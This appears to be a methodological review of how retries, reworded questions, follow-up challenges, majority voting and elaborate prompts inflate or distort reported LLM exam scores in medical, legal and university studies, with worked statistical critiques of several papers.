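Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, used this rule on a final exam in preventive medicine and psychiatry that 41 students at Dankook University in South Korea took in August 2023. They gave 49 of its multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting a new chat for each question. When an answer was wrong, they "asked the question again". They don't give the exact wording they used when asking again or say whether they did so in the same chat.

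| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 28 | 43 |
| After a second try at the errors | 40 | 46 |
| Expected if the second try were a random guess | 33.25 | 44.5 |

Each question had five options, so four remained after an error, and guessing randomly among them would fix a quarter of the errors on average. GPT-3.5 fixed 12 of its 21 errors, and guessing would do at least as well only about 0.2% of the time. GPT-4 fixed three of its six, and guessing would do at least as well 17% of the time.

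Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have "excellent learning ability", but the models had almost nothing to learn from, since nobody told them the right answer or explained the mistake. The comparison with students is also unfair, because the students had only one try. GPT-3.5's 40 points would have placed it fourth in the class, and GPT-4's 46 beat every student. An average student, with 29.5 points, would have reached 34.4 by guessing again at random on every wrong answer.

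The significance test has the same flaw. McNemar's test compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. For GPT-3.5 these were 12 and 0 (p = .001), but the second number could only be 0 because the researchers never repeated the 28 questions the model had got right. For GPT-4 the numbers were 3 and 0, which isn't significant (p = .248), although the paper's discussion describes the improvement as significant for both models.

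In 2023, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 335 questions on radiation and cancer biology five times, always in a new chat and with no added text (*Performance of large language models*, 2026). GPT-3.5's total stayed between 201 and 208, and GPT-4's between 269 and 274. The individual answers were less stable. Between the first two runs, GPT-3.5 changed 20 answers from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. (These changes are two questions off from the reported totals.) If the researchers had repeated only the questions each model first got wrong, GPT-3.5's total would have risen from 208 to 228, and GPT-4's from 272 to 285.

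In that experiment, a fresh run fixed 16% of GPT-3.5's errors, compared with 57% in the Korean study. The exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Korean retries did more than give the model another random attempt. If the Korean researchers asked again in the same chat, GPT-3.5's input included its first answer, and the repeated question hinted that this answer was wrong. The hint was always correct because the researchers repeated questions only after errors.

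### Retries compared with blind guessing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a more elaborate retry, in which a model was asked to find problems with its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. Following earlier studies, they first used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. They then repeated the test without the key, letting the model revise every answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on common-sense questions with five options.

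| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Two rounds of revision, stopping when right | 89.7 | 85.5 |
| Two random guesses instead, stopping when right | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| Two rounds of revision for every question | 41.8 | 80.0 |

Guessing twice at random among the remaining options, without repeating a guess, corrects half of the errors on average (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3), and four guesses correct all of them. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's revisions did barely better than guessing, and GPT-4's did worse. Without the key, GPT-3.5's score fell by 34 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them.

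Flores-Cohaila and colleagues also repeated the questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had missed on the Peruvian medical exam, up to three more times each. They gave no instructions the first time, asked "Are you sure?" and told the model to pretend to be a junior doctor the second time, and specified that the doctor was Peruvian the third time. GPT-3.5's errors fell from 41 to 12 and GPT-4's from 25 to 4. The researchers attribute the improvement to the added roles and context.

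However, fixing a third of the remaining errors at each attempt would also take GPT-3.5 from 41 to 12, regardless of how the prompts were worded. To test the effect of the roles, the researchers would have had to give the model the same number of attempts without them.

### Rewording only the missed questions

Researchers sometimes also reword a question when they ask it again, which makes it harder to tell whether the new wording or the second attempt raised the score. In June 2023, Farooq and Anwar (2023), in *ChatGPT Performance on Standardized Testing Exam*, tested GPT-3.5 on 100 quantitative questions from an official guide to the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school in the United States. It got 69 right. They then reworded the 31 questions it had missed, and the total rose to 84. They concluded that ChatGPT performs better with modified prompts.

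Some of the new wordings only clarify the question, for example by replacing "not equal to the square of an integer" with "not perfect squares". Others include part of the solution. One question asks how many three-digit odd numbers do not contain the digit 5. The new version adds that the first digit can be anything except 0 and 5, and the last any odd digit except 5. That leaves eight choices for the first digit and four for the last, so the model only has to work out that there are nine choices for the middle digit and multiply (8 × 9 × 4 = 288). For questions on the interquartile range, a measure of spread, the researchers first explained the correct method.

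The study compared 69 right answers out of 100 with 84 out of 100 in a t-test for two independent groups (p = .012). The groups weren't independent, because 69 of the 84 right answers were carried over from the first round. A test for paired answers wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would compare 15 improvements with no losses, and the design ruled out losses.

A proper test would ask GPT-3.5 all 100 questions again in both wordings. This would show how many of its 31 wrong answers become right when the original question is repeated, and how many of its 69 right answers become wrong after rewording. If repeating the question fixed 16% of the errors, as in the radiation biology exam, that would account for about five of the 15 gains. The rewordings may well explain much of the rest, but some of that improvement comes from the solution steps that people wrote.

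The result is still useful to the learners Farooq and Anwar were writing for. Someone with the answer key can see when ChatGPT is wrong and clarify the question to get a better explanation. But ChatGPT would not score 84% on new questions, because nobody would know which ones to reword.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no new information about the subject, but can change many of its answers. In *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2023) asked both models this after each of the 80 questions on a test of medical ethics and communication. GPT-4 answered 72 correctly and changed none of its answers. GPT-3.5 first answered 50 correctly, then changed 40 of those to wrong answers and corrected 14 of its 30 errors.

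GPT-3.5's final score was therefore 24 out of 80 (30%). If the researchers had asked "Are you sure?" only after errors, as in the Peruvian study, they would have reported 64 (80%).

Some models from late 2025 were also easy to sway. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. The researchers followed every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate branch of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" The table gives the number of right answers. The columns for follow-ups given only after errors are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

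| Model | First answers | "Are you sure?" after all | "Are you sure?" after errors only | "You are wrong!" after all | "You are wrong!" after errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 176 | 166 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 139 | 114 | 144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 141 | 49 | 142 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 85 | 77 | 91 |

When the researcher follows up only after wrong answers, every model's score improves, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 perform similarly. When the researcher follows up after every answer, "Are you sure?" cuts GPT-5.2's score by half but doesn't lower Claude's, while "You are wrong!" cuts Claude's by more than half. Following up only after errors can't reveal this weakness, because correct answers are never challenged.

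The content of the follow-up also matters. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked several small open-weight models short factual questions without answer options, then varied the user's next message. Asking again, with a warning not to change the answer unless sure it was wrong, corrected almost no errors. The message "I think that's wrong" made models abandon right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones. Tran also examined 81 questions that one model still got wrong after one repeat. Further repeats corrected two of these errors and a new chat corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

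The lack of answer options probably explains much of the contrast with the medical exams. On a multiple-choice question, a model that drops a wrong answer has only a few others to choose from, so it often picks the right one. On an open question, it can replace the wrong answer with many other wrong ones. A retry on an open question is therefore likely to help most when the researcher's message contains part of the answer.

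Law exams may be especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models given plausible arguments for a wrong answer changed their answers more often on topics such as professional law and moral disputes than on mathematics.

### Eight prompts and fifty courses

A researcher can collect several answers to every question and combine them, instead of retrying after errors. A majority vote takes the most common answer. An at-least-one-correct score counts a question as right if any of the answers was right. Suppose a model answers each yes-or-no question three times, and its attempts are independent.

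| Chance of being right in one attempt | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |

A majority vote helps only when the right answer is already the most likely one. It doesn't require the answer key, so it measures what someone could get by asking three times and choosing the most common answer. The at-least-one-correct score rises with more attempts even when the answers are random guesses.

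Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, report both. They collected 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. About 70% of the questions were in English and the rest in French, and 62% were multiple-choice. They left out questions that depend on images.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each question under eight prompts. Under three of them, the models had to answer directly, given the question alone, one worked example, or an instruction to answer as an expert. Under another three, they had to write out a chain of thought or more elaborate reasoning. Under the last two, they had to criticise or reflect on their answer and revise it.

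| How the researchers scored GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.1% |
| Majority vote over eight prompts | 65.8% |
| At least one of eight prompts correct | 85.1% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 9.2 points. Taking the most common answer across all eight prompts added only 0.7 more, so a user who tried them all would gain little. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% by majority vote.

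The last figure needs the most care. If someone guesses at random on a four-option question eight times, the chance that at least one guess is right is

1 − 0.75⁸ = 90%

The random guesser's 90% is higher than GPT-4's 85.1%, even though GPT-4 clearly knew far more. GPT-4's eight answers often repeated the same mistake. Nobody can guess the answer to an open question this way. A model that knew 80% of the answers and made the same mistakes every time would score 80% on this measure, ten points below the guesser. So a higher score can mean only that a model's wrong answers are more varied.

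Borges and colleagues reported the 85.1% because they wanted to know how vulnerable university courses are to students who use AI, and a student may recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it. The figure represents a student who always picks a correct answer when there is one among the eight, while the majority vote represents a student who knows nothing about the subject.

This is a sensible question to ask about a take-home assignment, but the researchers didn't test whether students can pick out the correct answer, which they would have to do to gain the 19.3 points between the majority vote and the maximum. The argument is also much stronger for open questions than for multiple-choice ones, because a multiple-choice paper already prints the correct answer among the options, and a student who could always recognise it wouldn't need GPT-4. The model's explanations might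 help a student choose, but they can also make a wrong option convincing.

The "majority" and "maximum" results are harder to interpret for open answers, which GPT-4 graded on a scale of 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0. Eight different essays give no single text to count votes for, so the "majority" result is the most common grade among the eight answers. A student with no knowledge of the subject could not tell which answers got that grade. The "maximum" is the highest of the eight grades, so an answer that GPT-4 marked too generously can raise it. Human graders checked 933 of the questions, and their average grade differed from GPT-4's by 2.75 points overall, but by as much as 26 in one course.

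The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the 85.1%. With answers chosen by majority vote, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses, and on the open questions in 77%. At a pass mark of 70%, it would have passed the multiple-choice questions in only 38% of the courses. These figures cover the written questions in the collection, which does not include projects or lab work.

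### Choosing the best prompt on the exam itself

A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the highest total makes a similar mistake on a larger scale. The model still gives only one answer per question under each prompt, but the researcher uses the answer key to choose which prompt's score to report. The highest total may owe something to luck as well as to a good prompt, so the same prompt tends to score lower on new questions, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

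Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each would score 70% over an endless supply of questions. If wording matters as much as in the earlier four-question example, their scores on a 100-question exam will have a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. On average, the best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who picks the best prompt would therefore report about 75% for a prompt whose true score is 70%. The inflation shrinks to about 1.5 points with 1,000 questions, so it matters most for exams of the usual length.

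Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often the top-ranked prompt changes. They wrote 20 prompts for a grade-school mathematics test and 20 for MMLU, and ran them on three small open-weight models. For each test, they drew five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions and ranked the prompts on each sample. The models always took the most probable next token, so the rankings differed mainly because the samples contained different questions.

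Even with 200 MMLU questions, a different prompt scored highest in each of the five samples for Mistral, and four different prompts came first for Qwen. Qwen's full rankings still agreed well across samples, with an average correlation of .86. Du and colleagues explain that weak prompts are easy to identify, but the order of the strong ones depends heavily on the sample. Trying several prompts can therefore show that one of them is bad, but a lead of a point or two at the top means very little.

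*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept the version that scored best on a set of 8 to 256 questions. On questions not used to choose the prompt, the gain in score shrank by about as much as a model of random noise predicted.

Reporting the best prompt's score can confuse how well that prompt did on the questions used to choose it with how well it will do on new ones, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. The highest score correctly identifies the prompt that did best on the original questions. Readers of an exam study usually want to know how well the chosen prompt will do on new questions, and measuring that takes a second set of questions unless the researcher fixes the prompt in advance.

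The number of prompts tried matters as much as the best score, because a reader who sees only one prompt and its score can't tell whether the researcher tried one prompt or fifty. The same bias affects studies that test many models and emphasize the best one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that keeping a public leaderboard's questions secret doesn't remove this bias, because a model can still be lucky in which questions are on the test.

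## Do elaborate prompts still raise exam scores on newer models?

Many exam studies compare the bare question with an elaborate prompt that combines several tactics, such as an expert role, format rules and worked examples. If the score rises, the comparison shows that the combination helped, but not which tactics did. This matters because some tactics only tell the model how to answer, while others give it part of what the exam tests. The table shows the difference for the question about Ann's lost letter.

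| Added to the prompt | Example | What it gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert role | "You are a professor of contract law" | No law |
| Format rules | "Use a heading for each issue" | No law, but a hint about what markers like |
| Worked example | A similar question with a good answer | A pattern to copy, and any law in that answer |
| Course materials | The lecture slides on acceptance | The postal rule and its exceptions |
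| Marking scheme | "Two marks for naming the postal rule" | The issue and the rule |

### Law exams with large gains

Alimardani (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence vs. law students*, used a criminal law final that 225 students sat under supervision at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Alimardani produced ten scripts with several AI models. For five of them, the models received only the exam. For the other five, they also received instructions on how to answer, lecture transcripts and slides, according to the news site InnovationAus in *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks*. Alimardani and an assistant copied the answers by hand into exam booklets under invented names. Five tutors marked them among the students' papers, and none suspected that AI had written any of the papers.

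In the University of Wollongong's *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam*, Alimardani reports that the unprompted scripts scored higher than 4.3% of students on average, and the prompted ones higher than 39.9%. Three of the unprompted scripts failed and two barely reached the pass mark of 50%. The prompted scripts scored 50%, 51.7%, 60%, 73.3% and 78%, averaging 62.6%, below the student average of 66%.

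Two strong scripts account for much of the gain, and chance may have affected which group they fell in. Among the unprompted scripts, GPT-4 produced one pass and one fail from the same prompt. The gap between the two groups is still large, but it reflects both the instructions and the lectures. The lectures contain the law and show how this course expects students to apply it, so the higher marks are not evidence that better wording alone would have helped. Supplying the lectures may still make the comparison with students fairer, because the students had attended them too.

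Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, also found a large effect on law school exams. GPT-4 was "a mediocre student" with basic prompts. With the best prompting it beat the average student, and even the average student who had GPT-4's help. *How AI is Reshaping Legal Skills Development and Practice*, from the Australian legal training centre Leo Cussen, describes the four methods they tried: pasting in the question, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving sample answers, and supplying lecture notes and other sources. Sample answers and lecture notes both contain law, which could itself raise grades. If the researchers chose the best method by its grades on these same exams, the winner's curse would also exaggerate its lead.

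Worked examples also helped GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Martinez (2024) found that the model scored significantly higher when given examples with written-out reasoning than with a basic prompt, and that changing the temperature made no significant difference.

Even an instruction about answer format can raise a score. Pursnani, Sermet and Demir (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the US Fundamentals of Engineering Exam*, tested GPT-4 on 134 practice questions and report a significant improvement from small prompt additions that left the questions' content unchanged. For example, they told the model to choose only from the listed options. This adds no engineering knowledge, but it can gain a mark when the model would otherwise have given an answer that isn't on the list.

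### Expert roles and longer instructions

Other early results were much less impressive. *The model student* (Stribling, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 in spring 2023 on nine graduate exams in biomedical science at the University of Florida, using three versions of the prompt. The simple prompt had almost no instructions. The expert prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field and gave detailed rules on format and length. The third version used the expert prompt, then had GPT-4 shorten every answer to about 65% of its length. None supplied course materials.

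On the eight exams that GPT-4 took with both the simple and the expert prompt, the scores did not differ significantly (p = 1.0). In genomics, both sets of answers earned 100% but were so alike that the instructor treated them as plagiarism and changed both marks to zero. Shortening the answers raised the mark from 70.0% to 74.3% in cancer epidemiology, where the originals were especially wordy. In two other courses, shortening them lowered marks by about 13%, and instructors complained of missing details.

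These results can't rule out a moderate effect. If the gain from the expert prompt varied between exams with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gain across eight exams would have to be about 6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only three exams allowed a comparison between the simple and shortened versions, and there the average gain would have to exceed 15 points for the same chance of detection.

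Maciąg, Bujak and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination*, tested the effect of the assigned role alone. They uploaded five past orthopaedics exams, each with 120 multiple-choice questions, to what they call ChatGPT-4, and told it to answer as a professor, a practising specialist or a resident (a doctor still training for the specialty). They report that the instructions were otherwise identical, but elsewhere they describe the professor prompt as more detailed and the resident prompt as more basic.

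ChatGPT averaged 81% across the three roles, compared with 57.64% for the human candidates. It scored highest in the resident role on several of the exams. Its pattern of right and wrong answers in the specialist role differed significantly from its patterns in the professor role (p = .016) and the resident role (p < .001).

The evidence that the role matters is weaker than the significance test suggests, because the test treats all 600 answers as independent. ChatGPT answered each exam in a single chat, so each role had only five chats, and anything that goes wrong in one can affect many of its 120 answers. Scores ranged from 68% to 86%, so one poor chat could explain much of the difference between roles.

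Maciąg and colleagues also had no run without a role, so their results can be used to compare one role with another but don't show whether any role scored higher than the plain question. *Principled Personas* (2025) does use that baseline, measuring the benefit of an expert role as the gap between the scores with and without it. It argues that a model should ideally show its competence without being told to act as an expert.

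### Five versions of ChatGPT

Testing whether prompts matter less for newer models requires giving several models the same exam with and without the same prompt. Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with medical school exams in Taiwan in *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants*. In a prompt that contained no medical information, they told the model that it was an expert medical educator and should answer concisely, justifying its reasoning step by step. Each model took each exam five times under both conditions, and two reviewers scored the answers without knowing the model or the prompt. The table shows the average scores in percent.

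| Model | Midterm, question alone | Midterm, with prompt | Final, question alone | Final, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| o1-mini | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| o1 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.8 |

Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved significantly. The significance tests compare repeated runs on the same questions, so they show that the gains recur on these exams but don't show whether gains on other exams would be as large.

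The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Another table shows o1-mini rising from 81.6% to 84.7% on the final, a gain close to GPT-4's. In both tables, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained, and GPT-4o and o1 changed by little more than a point in either direction.

Part of the decline occurs because the newer models started with higher scores and had less room to improve. On the midterm, the prompt recovered 10.6 of the 40.8 points that GPT-3.5 had lost, or 26%. If the prompt had worked equally well on o1, recovering the same share of o1's 8.2 lost points, o1 would have gained about 2 points. But o1's score fell by 0.2 points, and GPT-4o gained 1.0 point where the same calculation predicts 3.0.

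The rest is probably because newer models already reason step by step without being asked. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) assumes something similar, without testing it, to explain why a basic prompt and a step-by-step prompt gave comparable results with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix by rewording the prompt. For instance, a fifth of the medical questions used images, and telling a model to act as an expert won't help if it misreads an X-ray.

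### From Medprompt to o1

Microsoft's Medprompt, developed in 2023, was one of the most elaborate prompting methods for medical exams. For each exam question, a program searches a bank of questions with known answers for the most similar ones. It adds these to the prompt as worked examples, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier, leaving out any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the exam question several times with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer becomes the final one. The worked examples may also contain medical facts relevant to the question.

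Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, compared Medprompt with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which got only a simple prompt with no examples. The table shows scores on three of their tests, in percent. MedQA contains questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | GPT-4o, simple prompt | o1-preview, simple prompt |
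|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 95.8 | 89.1 | 93.6 |

An early version of GPT-4 scored 78.9% on MedQA without examples, so Medprompt's 90.2% was a large improvement, although the change of model version may account for some of it. The newer o1-preview scored even higher without Medprompt. On the Japanese exam, even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, matched GPT-4 Turbo with full Medprompt. Japan held that exam after o1-preview's training data ended, so o1-preview can't have memorised the answers. Medprompt still led on the clinical knowledge test.

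Nori and colleagues also tried the ingredients separately on o1-preview, running each version three times to allow for chance:

- Five worked examples significantly lowered the MedQA score, and worked examples hurt slightly on average across the tests.
- A prompt that described the task in more detail helped a little.
- A majority vote over several answers helped on every test.
- Telling the model to spend longer reasoning also raised its scores.

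The last two methods work by making the model compute more, and voting is expensive. Answering all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 with GPT-4o and worked examples (88% accuracy), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with o1-preview and a five-answer vote (96%).

Scores this high are also hard to interpret. Some MedQA questions have wrong answer keys or missing information, so Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview had already reached the highest meaningful score on the test. If so, a better prompt could make the model more accurate without raising its score.

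### When more rules lower the score

An elaborate prompt can even do harm. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested this on grade-school maths problems rather than an exam. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while a stricter one told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and ignore common sense.

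The strict rules seemed to help GPT-4o, which solved 97 of 100 problems with them and 93 with the step-by-step prompt. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice. With the strict rules, it took "0.75 gift bags per invited guest" literally and got the right answer. But the two prompts' results differed on only four problems, and all four would favor the same prompt by chance about one time in eight.

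On 1,317 problems, a model that Khan calls GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the strict prompt and 96.36% with the step-by-step prompt. That gap of about 31 problems is hard to attribute to chance. Khan argues that the strict prompt's rules made the stronger model read problems too literally. The model's identity is uncertain, though, because its label is dated October 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5.

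### Reasoning models on the law school admission test

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, provides the best evidence on later models. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, has multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension and requires no knowledge of law. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past tests under three prompts. The minimal prompt added only a line naming the question type and asking for the answer. The elaborate prompt told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for analysing arguments and eliminating options. The third asked for only a single letter. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models.

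| Model | Minimal | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any difference was smaller than 2 percentage points, which is much stronger evidence of similar scores than the lack of a significant difference. Requiring a single-letter answer did not lower scores because these models reason before they write the visible reply.

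The last two rows show small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. They got around 40% of the questions wrong, so they had plenty of room to improve, yet the elaborate prompt moved their scores by at most 1.5 points. A high starting score therefore can't be the only reason such prompts stop working. Either the prescribed method adds nothing to what the models already do, or the models lack an ability that instructions can't supply. The small models' scores varied too much to rule out an effect of 2 points.

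Ku also switched off the reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their scores by 3.4 and 2.5 points. Ku reports no results for the elaborate prompt with reasoning switched off, so the study does not show whether the prompt can make up the loss.

A shorter test could easily have suggested the opposite. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, the Llama-based model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% when it had to answer with only a letter, a significant difference (p = .010) that disappeared on the larger set. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly with the minimal prompt, partly by luck, but missed one with the elaborate prompt and three when limited to a letter.

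Majority voting raised the scores of the six larger models by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Ku treats this as negligible, but when scores are this close to the maximum, a gain of less than 2 points can remove most of the remaining errors. GPT-5 had 28 wrong answers before voting, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong.

### When the prompt supplies missing information

LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a prompt can't add a missing fact, but it can for university assignments. In *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content*, Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026) tested this on digital health courses at La Trobe University in Australia by adding help in stages. For three written tasks, they gave GPT-4 the full instructions, then had it write the answer section by section, and then added the marking rubric. Finally, they repeated the last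 version with o1-preview.

The fourth task was to write database queries in SQL. Its second stage added the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. The table shows the marks in percent.

| Task | Instructions only | Sections, or schema for SQL | Rubric added | Same help, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital health solution | 56 | 60 | 69 | 63 |
| Business case | 62 | 68 | 67 | 64 |
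| Reflection on a work placement | 53 | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| SQL queries | 17 | 47 | 49 | 56 |

Including the schema made the clearest difference, raising the score from 17% to 47%. Without it, GPT-4 got every table and column name wrong because it had no way of knowing them. The gain therefore comes more from correcting an unfair test than from skilful prompting.

The rubric's effect ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 10. Students had also received the rubrics, so sharing them with the model gave it no advantage over students. The markers did not know which scripts were AI-written. But each mark comes from a single script and normally a single marker, so differences of a few points could easily be due to the marking.

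The placement task shows that a rubric can help a model score well even when it lacks the relevant experience. ChatGPT had never been on a placement, so it invented one. With the rubric, its account earned 80% and praise for its detail, while the best student script got 70%. The rubric specified which competencies to mention and what kind of evidence to offer, and the marker couldn't check whether the events described had happened.

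With the same help, the newer o1-preview beat GPT-4 on the SQL queries but scored lower on all three written tasks. Its reflection fell to 55% because the marker found it shallow and repetitive. Wani and colleagues never ran o1-preview without the schema and rubric, so their results don't show whether a reasoning model depends on them less. Such a model might work out some of the rubric's criteria from the assignment, but without the schema it would still have to guess the names in the database.

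## Which way of asking supports which conclusion?

Giving GPT-4 the database schema made the La Trobe test fairer. Most kinds of help are harder to judge because the same prompt can support one conclusion and undermine another. A researcher may want to compare the model with human candidates, learn how well it will perform for ordinary users, or measure the best it can do.

### Should the model get exactly what the candidates got?

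A minimal prompt shows what someone gets by pasting in the question, and many studies compare that score with the candidates' marks. The argument for this comparison is that equal treatment requires giving the model the same printed question the candidates answered. Because a minimal prompt has no added words, the researcher also can't include a hint or try several wordings and report the best result.

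But candidates know many things that aren't on the exam paper, such as which course they are taking, which country it deals with, how long an answer should be and what their examiner likes. In January 2023, Gandhi, Joesph and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the 40 questions of a public health exam that 94 students had taken at a medical college in Hyderabad. They kept the prompts similar to the students' questions for uniformity, but *Performance of ChatGPT on the India Undergraduate Community Medicine Examination* (2024) lists this as a limitation. They argue that students concentrate on one subject, while ChatGPT covers many and needs more specific and detailed prompts.

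The markers commented that ChatGPT's answers paid too little attention to India and lacked the subheadings that some students used. A line in the prompt naming the country and the expected layout might have fixed both faults without giving the model any medical knowledge, though the researchers didn't test this.

ChatGPT still averaged 66.7%, against about 44% for the students. The comparison was unequal even though the wording was similar. The exam was a practice run that didn't count towards the students' qualification, so they may not have tried very hard, and the markers knew which answers were ChatGPT's.

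Giving the model the same information as the candidates is a better standard than giving it the same wording. The prompt should state what every candidate knew about the exam, and nothing that candidates had to work out for themselves. It can say "This is a final-year exam in India, and this question carries 15 marks", but not "Remember to discuss vaccination" unless the candidates were told the same.

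It is harder to decide whether to give the model course materials. Students who attended the lectures have forgotten some of what they heard, whereas a model given the transcript can refer to it while answering. Supplying the transcript is fair if the exam is open-book, but it gives the model an advantage over students if the exam is closed-book.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argues that GPT-4 effectively takes the closed-book American bar exam "open-book", because it has absorbed so much text in training. This is only partly convincing as an objection to treating the model and human candidates equally, since candidates also rely on what they remember from reading, and a model without search can't look up a passage from its training text. The argument is stronger as an objection to inferring from a high score that the model is competent as a lawyer.

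### Which people should the model be compared with?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400, with multiple-choice questions and essays each counting for half. OpenAI did not document how it calculated the percentile. Martínez found that the 90th percentile roughly matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The table shows GPT-4's estimated percentile against four groups.

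| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows rest on an assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. On that basis, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who pass, the share below GPT-4 is therefore

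(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in its own conversion table for a score of 300.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time takers are the natural group for judging whether GPT-4 did better than most people attempting the bar exam, since including repeaters counts some people twice. The claim that it did better than most lawyers requires a comparison with people who passed, and by that comparison it is false.

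The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, on the news site VnExpress. Their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, holds despite the criticism, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. The essay percentiles are less certain, because the researchers compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers instead of using the official rubric, had no reported training as bar examiners, and at first marked without blinding. If trained examiners had given the essays 9 fewer points, GPT-4 would have dropped from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th.

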